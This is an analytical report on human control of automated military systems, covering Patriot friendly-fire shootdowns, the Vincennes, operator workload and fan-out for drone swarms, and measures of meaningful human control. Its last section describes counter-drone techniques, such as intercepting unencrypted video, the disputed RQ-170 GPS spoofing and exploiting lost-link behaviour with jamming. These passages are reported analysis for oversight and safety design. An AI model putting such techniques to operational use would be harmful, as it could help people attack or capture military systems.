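Hawley attributes the false missile track on the screens to electromagnetic interference between radars, and Postol, a physicist at MIT, has shown how it can arise when two similar radars follow one aircraft. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. If it picks up an echo of the other radar's pulse 10 microseconds late, it places a second object 1.5 kilometres behind the real one (the speed of light times the delay, halved because an echo travels both ways). If the delay grows by another 10 microseconds every second, this second object appears to move at 1.5 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of a short-range ballistic missile.

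Central Command's findings, reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), differ from Hawley's account of how the launch order came about. In the official version, two batteries and a command centre reinforced one another's error. A second battery would normally be a good check on the first, but if interference between batteries created the phantom, the second battery's agreement was very weak evidence of a real missile.

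### Stating the context in numbers

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war. The Defense Science Board compared these with the nine missile engagements and put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1, though dividing the two figures gives about 4,600 to 1.

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of friendly flights. The table applies these invented error rates to a test range where half the objects are threats, to the war as it happened, and to two hypothetical versions of the war in which Iraq fired more missiles.

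| Setting | Threats | Friendly flights | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Iraq, heavy attack | 500 | 41,000 | 495 | 41 | 92% |
| Iraq, moderate attack | 100 | 41,000 | 99 | 41 | 71% |
| Iraq, as it happened | 9 | 41,000 | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |

Suppose a crew learned to believe every alarm on the test range, where 999 in 1,000 would have been correct. If it kept doing so in Iraq with the same detector, it would have been wrong about four times in five.

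The real Patriot did much better than the invented detector. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, so about 82 per cent were against real missiles. The two wrong engagements killed three people, even though two in 41,000 flights is an error rate of one in 20,500, about one-twentieth of the invented detector's.

The table makes Patriot look better by grouping all threats together. All nine enemy missiles were ballistic, while the Tornado set off an alarm for an anti-radiation missile. The Defense Science Board's summary lists no engagement of a real anti-radiation missile. If Iraq fired none, every such alarm in the war was false, and improving the detector's ability to catch threats could not have changed that.

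An error rate also needs a unit. There were about 60 Patriot batteries in the region, and the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If all 60 had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million pairs of battery and flight. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per pair would then produce about 2,500 false alarms, or 80 a day, while the same rate per flight would produce 41 in the whole war. A form that lists only "false-alarm rate: 0.1 per cent" doesn't show which of the two rates is meant.

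Nobody could have proved on a test range that the system was good enough. For nine in ten alarms to be real in that war, the detector would have had to raise no more than about one false alarm per 41,000 friendly flights. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need roughly 123,000 independent friendly flights in a row without a false alarm (with no failures in *n* trials, the plausible upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*). They could instead replay recorded air traffic through the software, which is cheaper but leaves out whatever nobody recorded. Otherwise, they would have to treat the rate as unproven and give the crew another way to check alarms.

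To be useful, an answer to the question about context needs the expected number of friendly flights, a range for each type of enemy missile, and the share of friendly aircraft likely not to reply when queried. "Iraq, heavy coalition air traffic" would have been true but too vague to be much use. If one in a hundred friendly aircraft had not replied, 410 friendly flights would have looked the same to a Patriot crew as the Tornado did, at least on IFF.

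The answer should also state how long the system will run. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that the software's timing lost precision when it ran for too long. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but did not rush to release it because they doubted that anyone would run the system for long without restarting it.

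### What the crew was deciding

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator who freezes or does not understand the screen in automatic mode has therefore in effect approved the shot. Both cases would probably count as a single decision by one party in the Australian taxonomy. On Hawley's account, though, it is doubtful that anyone decided to fire at the F/A-18.

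Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where firing at almost anything was a reasonable default. Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace, and Hawley says that the army never fully grasped the difference. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. It came to rely on the mode after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Scuds. Like the desert classifier moved to the city, the automatic mode was carried over to a setting it wasn't designed for, though the change was slower and more people were watching.

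Hawley does not want to abolish the mode. People who insist on approving each shot will be too slow against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. The right default depends on the kind of attack and on how much harm each mistake would do. If only 18 per cent of alarms are real, firing at every one makes sense only when a missed threat does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a wrong shot (82 divided by 18). A ballistic missile carrying a chemical warhead towards a camp full of troops could easily exceed that ratio, but an anti-radiation missile aimed at a single radar might not. A crew with one minute to decide cannot work this out, so someone has to do it beforehand and turn it into a rule.

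The shot was also nearly irreversible, since an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight only within seconds. A crew that held its fire could still fire a little later, and a short wait would probably have prevented the Tornado shootdown. A useful answer to the question about decision type would have included how long a crew could safely wait for each kind of target.

### The *Vincennes*, where the software was right

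The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system gave accurate altitudes, but the crew reported that the plane was descending. In Kuwait, the Patriot crew believed software that was wrong. An instruction to trust the system would have helped in 1988 but did harm in 2003, so "operators should trust the system appropriately" is a poor checklist item.

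The decision aid that Devitt and colleagues suggest in the Australian report might have prevented this error, depending on why the crew made it. There are at least three explanations.

The simplest explanation is that the display was hard to read under stress. Ding reports that it did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Some crew may also have mistaken a shrinking distance for a shrinking altitude. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s and had used its forerunners in Vietnam, had argued for a climb-or-descent indicator until he was screaming at his boss. If this explanation is correct, the Australian argument is right that better information would have helped, but a simple arrow on the display could have provided it without AI.

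In a different reconstruction, by Captain Kristen Dotterway, Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number (the label the system gives to an aircraft) and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have received correct data for the Navy aircraft, which was descending, and could have mistaken it for the airliner's. A decision aid that used the same track numbers might have made the same mistake and attached a confidence score to it. It would have helped only if it also warned the crew that the number had changed.

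The official investigations favoured the psychological explanation that the crew expected an Iranian attack and unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. Ding notes that later studies have undermined this explanation in favour of information overload and clumsy displays. If the official explanation is true, the captain had good data but his team misread it, and they might have misread one more correct message too. About four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

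The Australian argument therefore holds for a well-designed aid if the first explanation is right, but is shaky if either of the other two is. The case is better evidence for testing displays on tired, frightened people than for adding AI. The navy had tested Aegis under easier conditions. A report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, found that crews in the sea trials could work out roughly when and from where a threat would come. The auditors had finished their interviews before the shooting, so hindsight cannot have shaped the answers.

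### What changed after 2003

The quickest and most drastic change came after the second shooting, when the air force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, Hawley regards this as removing Patriot from combat. There were no more Patriot launches in that war, but no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested. It was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

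The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the encrypted IFF mode and giving crews more control, and suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out its own recommendations. These included an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, such as the one the Tornado's crew could not see.

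The US Army added oversight to its firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. In Hawley's view, the most important change was that the army accepted that the system can be wrong. But the army did not make training much longer, and it still reassigned people before they became experts. In later operational tests, crews facing unscripted situations still produced incidents like those of 2003.

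Friendly fire has continued with other weapon systems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's IFF system had malfunctioned, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators who had just come on shift did not know this. The Tornado's crew had also been unaware of a silent IFF fault in 2003, but in 2024 the fault was on the ship that fired.

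The cause of a more recent case, the loss of three American F-15s over Kuwait in the early weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, is disputed. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, while anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of what Central Command called incorrect targeting by another US aircraft (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The investigation into that incident has only begun.

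### Questions to ask before the war

These questions would have revealed most of the Patriot problem. The right-hand column separates what people knew before the first shot from what they learned later.

| Question | What people knew beforehand |
|---|---|
| How many friendly flights will there be for each enemy missile, at the lowest and highest plausible number of missiles? | Planners could estimate the flights. Nobody knew that Iraq's missiles would lead to only nine engagements. |
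| Which missiles in the classification criteria does this enemy have? | The criteria were generic, and the Ministry of Defence refers to a known threat from Iraq that could have narrowed them. |
| How often do friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query, and would their crews notice? | The encrypted mode had done poorly in many exercises, as the Defense Science Board found. The Tornado's crew did not know about their own fault. |
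| Has the software ever taken an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile? | Yes, in operational testing. According to Ding, nobody corrected it or put it into operator training. |
| Which equipment and codes will this battery lack on its first night? | The communications equipment was in transit, and a check of the battery would have shown that the codes were missing. |
| In each mode, which orders or switches cause a launch? | The designers knew. The tactical director either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot what it meant. |
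| What appears on the screen when neighbouring batteries track the same aircraft? | Probably few people knew. Ding calls these false tracks relatively unpredictable. |

Good questions are easy to write once the accident reports are out. A list drawn up in 2002 would have contained many others, perhaps about sandstorms and spare parts, and nobody could have been sure which seven mattered. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about automatic mode, and one of the army's investigators later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. But Hawley also says that his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make and very weak at predicting when and how often. A commander in 2002 could have agreed with his paper and still not known whether the danger justified slowing the defence against missiles that might carry chemical warheads.

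Hindsight also affected how the army treated its own people. Its board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair to someone who had done what the army had trained him to do. A Central Command spokeswoman told Ricks that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Several of the checklist's questions already had answers, but those answers changed nothing. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that the IFF problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. Another form recording the problem would probably not have helped unless someone who read it could hold back the batteries, or at least change their default.

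The questions also have to be asked at different times. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field, and so calls for certification before the government awards a contract. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) reports similar views from practitioners, who want buyers and testers to identify a system's known limits and expected contexts of use. Early review is right for the classification criteria and the all-or-nothing automatic mode, because both were easiest to change at the design stage. But no contract officer could have known that one battery would arrive in Kuwait without its radios. Only the unit could find that out, in the last days before the war, and it needed an order to leave the launchers on standby until the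 radios came.

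## One operator and several uncrewed vehicles: how people and system work together

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to check one target. An operator who supervises a dozen drones may have several such checks waiting at once, so the answer to the checklist's question about people must also cover how many machines each person can handle. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* (DSTG-TR-3847) examines a command system of this kind. The group calls the study the first formal application of the 2021 Australian method.

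### The prototype and the imagined system

The system in the study is imaginary, but the group modelled it closely on Allied IMPACT (AIM), a research prototype built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one AIM operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so the group estimates that one operator could replace 68 people.

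An AIM operator "calls a play", a term from American football, by choosing a task such as "search an area" instead of steering the vehicles. AIM then proposes a vehicle and a plan, and a module called COMPACT checks the plan against rules such as airspace limits. To fire a weapon, the operator has to complete nine steps in another module, Authority Pathway, one of which requires approval from command. Commanders also authorize AIM in advance to do some things on its own, such as sending spare vehicles to patrol the base.

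The imagined version would also estimate the operator's mental workload from voice and eye movements, and take over more tasks when the workload was high. Machine learning would replace the person who watches the vehicles' sensor feeds.

One person did the study in about eight weeks by reading documents, interviewing six experts, seeing a demonstration of AIM, working through the method's 20 topics, and writing seven scenarios in which something goes wrong. Nobody tested the scenarios. Two of the experts also co-authored the study, and one of them, Kate Devitt, was the method's lead author.

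The study used the six-item checklist only loosely. Items A and B became background research, and most of the findings came from the 20 topics. This suggests that item C, the single sentence on operators and misuse, was not much help in finding problems.

### What the study found

Many of the most concrete findings on effectiveness came from operators' complaints about the 2018 exercise. AIM did not alert them to new chat messages, and they sometimes missed critical information. It also gave them no way to acknowledge a message, so no one could tell from the logs whether an operator had ignored a warning or never seen it. The group adds that showing everything would overwhelm people, and that a slower or less accurate algorithm that reasons more like a person may sometimes help them more.

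The group describes two integration faults. Authority Pathway failed to update during a weapons engagement, and the module that briefs operators gave details of an engagement that Authority Pathway did not appear to have approved. The system's parts come from four countries, so testing every combination is practically impossible. The group therefore wants common standards for testing and repair, and a procedure for telling operators about updates.

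A more dangerous flaw in the authority pathway was that operators could not always tell which of several engagements the nine-step tool referred to. They could therefore complete every step correctly for the wrong target. The group warns that a mistake with this tool could leave the operator liable for war crimes.

The tools can also be too strict. In one scenario, an operator wants to send a drone briefly through civilian airspace late at night, and air traffic control agrees. COMPACT blocks the route without explaining why, and the drone arrives after the mission has ended.

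The findings on confidence are more limited. AIM gave no confidence estimates, and the group recommends adding them. In the group's example, a ground robot finds toys in a building, and the system classifies the occupants as probably children. The commander accepts the classification, but the occupants are fighters.

To consider resilience, the group imagines a cyberattack that disables the system while one operator is managing 30 vehicles. Doing the work by hand would take about 120 people, and the operator last practised months ago. If AIM's vehicles lost contact, they could finish a mission and return to a set position, but this would not help the operator give them new orders. A useful checklist answer would state how many vehicles the operator can still manage after such a failure and what the rest will do.

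The study also identifies three gaps in policy, although the group did not have time for a thorough check of existing policies:

- **Accountability.** Someone has to decide what operators and commanders answer for when a system acts by itself or recommends an action. The group uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine that they barely controlled. It also asks whether the operator's rank should rise if the job replaces dozens of people. Naming an Accountable Officer, as the 2026 policy does, still leaves open what the operator answers for.
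- **Training.** Operators and commanders need to know how the system reaches its recommendations and when to question them. Designers need to know which decisions their military colleagues will have to answer for.
- **Data.** The group wants standards for collecting, processing, storing and reusing data. In one scenario, developers train the voice monitor mostly on white men who are native English speakers. It misjudges other people's workload, and the armed forces turn them down as operators.

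The group called the method comprehensive and effective, and found the individual topics particularly helpful. It also wanted definitions, a guidebook with examples, a way to pick out the topics that matter for a given system, and three or four questions linking each topic to the checklist.

That verdict is weak evidence. Devitt was assessing her own method, and nobody compared the results with what a good engineer would have found by reading the operators' complaints without the method. AIM was also never going into service, so the findings could not affect a decision to approve it. The study does show that one person can apply the topics in eight weeks and produce a sensible list of problems.

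### How many vehicles one person can handle

The group asks whether there is a limit to how many vehicles an operator can reasonably manage, but does not calculate one. *GURU* (2026) cites DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as saying that military drones in 2019 still normally had at least one operator per aircraft.

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* offers a rough formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to understand the robot's situation and give it new instructions.

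fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs a 15-second check by the operator. While it works, the operator can check four others, which makes five drones. If each check takes 45 seconds, the same calculation gives 2.3, so the operator can handle only two drones, even though they are just as autonomous as before. A project team that promises both careful checks and many vehicles should therefore have to show its figures.

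With a neglect time of 60 seconds, an operator controlling 17 vehicles separately would have less than four seconds for each interaction. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on a military swarm project, explains how group commands avoid this limit. If one 15-second command directs four vehicles, each vehicle takes up 3.75 seconds of the operator's time and the fan-out rises to 17. However, a mistaken command also misdirects all four vehicles.

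The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the drones need attention one at a time. Five drones at 15 seconds each fill the whole 75-second cycle. If a jammer disrupts all five at once, the last one waits 60 seconds before the operator looks at it.

Queues also form by chance. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 60 and 15 seconds, a standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) gives an average wait of about 19 seconds. At a typical moment, one of the five drones is waiting and the operator is usually busy with another, so only about three are doing useful work. The operator is still idle about a fifth of the time, when no drone needs attention. A manager who saw only that idle time might add a sixth drone, which would raise the average wait to 27 seconds.

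A sixth drone may still be worth having. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found, in simulations of robots surveying an area, that the maximum useful team was always at least as large as the fan-out. A half-minute wait does little harm in a survey because the ground is unlikely to change in that time, but it matters much more when the drone is following a car towards a checkpoint.

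The number of vehicles an operator can handle also depends on how much the operator trusts them. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. In their study, the older models overestimated fan-out, and the overestimate grew with the gap between the two times. If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds but the operator checks it every 30, the operator can handle three drones instead of five. If the operator leaves it alone for two minutes, it may achieve nothing in the second minute.

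### Trials and experiments with operators

The strongest evidence that one person can manage far more than five vehicles comes from a DARPA exercise at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Two trained commanders took turns directing ground and air robots through a virtual-reality headset, mostly by assigning tactics to groups. Software estimated their workload from physical measurements and a model of visual demand. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent were above the overload threshold, and the commanders completed their missions.

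If those estimates were evenly spread over time, 3.2 per cent would be about two minutes in every hour. But IEEE Spectrum reported that overload most often came when a commander had to create several new tactics or look up which vehicles were available. In a battle, a commander probably has to improvise at the worst moments, so the workload when the plan fails is more informative than the average workload.

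The commanders also never had to make the hardest judgement, such as whether a man on a roof was holding a rifle or a broom. Printed tags stood in for fighters, civilians and explosives, and the robots identified each one by looking up its number in a table. The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can direct 100 robots, but little evidence of whether that person could also check their targets.

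*Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, a much smaller study, had a far less encouraging result. Five of six people who operated ScanEagles, small reconnaissance aircraft, violated airspace when they managed more than one. They found it hard to deal with two or more errors at once and to avoid tunnel vision while fixing one. Six people are too few for a reliable rate, but such failures are to be expected when requests arrive together.

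Operators' opinions cannot replace such tests. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested software that suggests what a drone operator should do next. People thought they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the software and 6.83 without it. Those figures measure confidence, and the operators mostly just followed the advice.

Armed forces are experimenting with swarms. In June 2026, the Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that Australian, American and British soldiers had programmed drones to search for targets in English woodland. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2026) described a flight test in which someone aboard one aircraft used a tablet to command two others that stood in for combat drones. Lockheed Martin, which ran the test with the laboratory, wrote that such autonomy can cut pilots' workload, though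 as a manufacturer it has a commercial interest in that claim.

The newest controlled experiments have clearer designs, but they generally used civilians. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) recruited 34 people online. Each watched a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, named the colour of the one that vanished, and rated the workload from 1 to 7. People tended to rate the workload higher when the previous clip had shown slightly more drones than when it had shown the same number. This difference disappeared after large changes, but large increases made people less accurate.

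Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could deliberately use a large change to reset the operator's workload. That seems premature, given that the study used seven-second clips. A more modest lesson is that taking two drones away from an overloaded operator may not bring immediate relief, so the software should probably act before the overload starts.

Another way to help operators is to change the signals they receive. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested people who monitored ground and air vehicles for hazards. Touch signals, with or without a display, improved awareness compared with a display alone and did not increase workload. But the study measured awareness with a rating scale, and people can feel well informed and still miss something.

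Two Australian experiments tested what the operator should see. In both, students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, and defence experts advised on the displays. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students 120 missions each, half of them with a recommendation. The recommendations made choices faster and more accurate, but they also made the students worse at noticing when the system's information was wrong. An operator with a recommendation may therefore perform better overall and check less.

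The other experiment casts doubt on the Defence Science and Technology Group's advice on confidence. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students complete 200 missions each with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Showing how the system had reached its advice helped, but labelling the advice "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall benefit. When the label showed lower confidence, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. A better-calibrated confidence number might help more, but a project team should test its confidence display before counting it as a safeguard.

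### What an answer on human integration must specify

The system and figures in the table are invented. In the example, one operator supervises drones that scout ahead of a supply convoy.

| The answer must specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Who starts, approves and stops each action | The operator starts each search, and the drone picks its own route. Only the convoy commander can halt or divert the convoy because of a warning. Either person can stop a drone, which then circles. In trials, drones obeyed within six seconds. |
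| What the operator sees, including uncertainty | Each warning comes with the picture, its age and the features that triggered it. A separate sign marks objects unlike anything in the training data. If the video fails, the screen goes blank and does not freeze on the last image. |
| How long a check takes | On average 15 seconds, but one check in ten takes over 35. A drone works for about 60 seconds between requests. The formula allows five drones and we assign four, which cuts the average wait from 19 seconds to 12. |
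| What happens when the operator is overloaded | When three requests are waiting, the system pauses the least urgent search and alerts a second operator. It never approves a request by itself. |
| What happens when the operator is absent | After 30 seconds without a response, the drones circle. After five minutes they fly home, and the convoy commander gets an alarm. |
| What happens when the operator disagrees | The operator can reject any warning or route with one button and explain later. Airspace limits are locked, but the screen shows which limit applies, and the convoy commander can lift it after speaking to air traffic control. |
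| What training is needed | Twenty hours, four of them with deliberate faults in the system, and a monthly session flying one drone by hand with the software switched off. |

The first row has to cover each action separately, because a human may be in the loop for firing but not for choosing the route that brings a drone to the target. It also has to state whether an action goes ahead if the operator does not respond, which was the difference between Patriot's two modes.

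Estimates of how long a check takes should come from trials with the people who will use the system, because designers who know the display well will be faster than a tired corporal. The slowest checks matter more than the average, since they cause queues and probably include most of the difficult cases. Time pressure can also change how people check. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on automation when pressed for time, although the task was civilian.

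The overload row is the hardest to fill in well, because letting the software take over can make matters worse. In another of the group's scenarios, a tired operator gives several vehicles low-priority jobs. The software detects the fatigue and starts assigning vehicles itself, but under its rules it can't reassign any that the operator has already used. It therefore sends less and less suitable vehicles to urgent missions, and the operator notices too late to fix the problem. In the same exercise, an alert operator who keeps control does much better. Adding a second person costs more than using software, but is probably safer if the first operator's past decisions need changing.

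### Measuring whether a person has real control

A team could fill in every row and the operator could still be a formality, approving whatever appears on the screen. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, call this "nominal human control", where a person is in the system mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame, without enough time, understanding or power to change the outcome. They work at Britain's defence science laboratory, but their paper is research, not official policy.

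British policy opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase "context-appropriate" allows for cases in which live supervision is impossible because an enemy jams the link, the attack is too fast or there are too many vehicles. In such cases, commanders can exercise control beforehand by limiting the area, the duration and the permitted actions, and by setting conditions for aborting. This demands a lot of planners, who have to foresee the legal and moral problems that the machine might encounter.

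Boardman and McNeish list six things a person needs for control, which a NATO team developed and treated as matters of degree. A NATO group then turned them into draft requirements for buyers. One is that a system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation and act. The square brackets mark a blank that each project has to fill with a measurable figure. The requirements are a clear improvement on "a human decides", but a project loses that improvement if it fills the blanks with vague terms. The right-hand column below lists measurements that could be used instead.

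| What the person needs | A possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | In simulated missions, how often does the system let the operator choose the option that experts think best? |
| Power to change what the system does | When the operator orders a stop at a random moment, including under jamming, how many vehicles obey, and how fast? |
| Time | Is the slowest tenth of checks still faster than the system's deadline for acting? |
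| Understanding of the situation | If the screen suddenly goes blank, can the operator say where each vehicle is and who is near it? |
| Understanding of the system | How many planted errors does the operator catch, and how many correct recommendations does the operator wrongly reject? |
| Ability to predict the system | If the mission pauses, can the operator say what each vehicle will do in the next minute? |

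The planted errors are probably the most informative test, because accuracy and approval rates don't show whether operators are checking the recommendations. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a student who accepted all the advice would have been right in 150 of 200 missions without looking at the map. With a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, careful and careless operators would both approve nearly everything. They would differ only on the wrong recommendations, which are too rare in ordinary operations to judge an operator by.

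Testers therefore have to add errors in a simulator, and spread them thinly enough that operators do not start looking for them. Even if operators catch all of thirty planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Testers also have to count wrong rejections, since an operator who refuses everything would catch every error but make the system useless.

A good test result applies only to the number of vehicles, the pace and the display used in the test. Boardman and McNeish want armed forces to reassess human control during operations as conditions change, and admit that doing this quickly will be hard. A unit could at least repeat the stop test and plant a few errors again whenever it gets new software or adds a vehicle. If an operator catches nine in ten errors with four drones but only six in ten with eight, the commander has a reason to go back to four.

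## Military drones from 2009 to 2026: misuse, capture and enemy deception

In item C of the Australian checklist, "countermeasures" are protections that stop people from misusing a system. Soldiers usually use the word for something the enemy does to make a system fail, such as jamming its radio or putting out decoys. A commander needs to know about both, and can learn almost nothing about one from a good answer about the other.

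In the hypothetical supply convoy, one operator supervises four scout drones. A password, a log and a standing order may stop another unit from borrowing the software to search a town, but they don't stop an enemy from parking three plywood trucks beside the road as decoys. An army sets the rules for its own people and can check its records to see who broke them. The enemy can watch the drones fly and then decide what to do. The checklist answer about enemy deception therefore has to come from trials in which someone plays the enemy, and it needs a date because the enemy's tactics can change.

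The two answers can also conflict. To prevent misuse of stolen drones, designers might make each drone shut down whenever it loses contact with its base, but anyone with a jammer could then switch off the whole fleet.

Devitt and colleagues discuss two drone incidents under the heading of misuse. An enemy was certainly responsible for the first, but people still dispute whether anyone was responsible for the second.

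### The Predator video feeds

In December 2008, American troops in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held recordings of video from the Predator, a remotely flown American drone, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. Troops found more recordings on other laptops in July 2009, and the story became public that December. The militants had intercepted the video with a commercial program, which they could do because the link was unencrypted.

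Officials found no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone. Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* reported that a former intelligence official compared the insurgents' interception of drone video to criminals listening to a police scanner. But the video could show militants which buildings and roads the Americans were watching. An ordinary performance test would not have revealed the problem, because the drones were working properly.

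The military had known for more than a decade that the video was unencrypted, but had assumed that its adversaries could not exploit this. That may have been a fair judgement in the 1990s, but nobody seems to have revisited it as the equipment got cheaper. By 2009 the repair was slow because at least 600 drones and thousands of ground stations needed upgrading. A better entry on a form would have been: "The video is unencrypted. We accept this while intercepting it takes specialist equipment, and will check the price of that equipment every year."

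The same weakness came back in Ukraine. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews, describes small attack drones that sent analogue video. A soldier with a portable receiver could watch the video and work out what the drone was about to hit. Newer digital links make this much harder.

### The RQ-170

In December 2011, an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone, came down in north-eastern Iran. Iran showed it on television with a dent in one wing and banners hiding its underside, and American military sources confirmed the loss.

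Iran's version comes mainly from an unnamed engineer who was working on the captured drone and was quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's link to its operators, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals. By his account, the drone landed in Iran while its instruments showed it at its base in Afghanistan, and the landing damaged its underside because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

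American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". Some outside experts found the method plausible, and the officials could not explain how Iran got the drone almost intact. However, The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) noted that a Sentinel that lost its link was supposed to circle until the link returned or the fuel ran out, rather than land by itself. Aeronautical engineers added that it navigated mainly by inertial sensors, which track an aircraft's own movements without using radio signals. The hijacking is therefore possible but unproven, although Devitt and colleagues report it as fact.

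Whether or not Iran's story is true, the project team for any drone that will fly over hostile territory should ask how the drone checks its position when the satellite signal might be false, and what an enemy could learn by capturing it. Even if this drone malfunctioned, Iran got a nearly complete aircraft. The engineer also claimed that Iran had developed its technique by taking apart drones captured earlier, so a single loss could endanger the rest of the fleet.

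### Jamming in Ukraine

Jamming is now routine. Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026), in *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo*, report that drone users in contested areas say "GPS is dead". One front-line operator told them that his side had lost 15 reconnaissance drones in one day. Their evidence comes mostly from interviews during a visit to Kyiv in autumn 2025, and that day's losses may not be typical.

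An enemy can exploit the way a drone behaves after losing its link. Some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a good signal, which would probably look like a sensible answer on a pre-deployment checklist. In The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a Ukrainian officer says his unit switches its jammer on and off to keep a drone turning back and forth until it runs out of fuel.

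One solution is to replace the radio with a cable. Fibre-optic drones unwind a thin glass thread behind them, which no jammer can affect. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that they made up 70 per cent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. But the spool is heavy, and the thread catches on trees. Molloy's interviewees describe Russian drones that had to slow down in thick vegetation, where Ukrainian soldiers shot them with shotguns.

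The other solution is to let the drone finish the attack alone. The operator picks a target on the screen, and the software keeps tracking that patch of the image and steers towards it even if the link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so hitting a target takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The estimate is from early 2025 and draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in promoting drones. Even half that improvement would explain why armies want the software.

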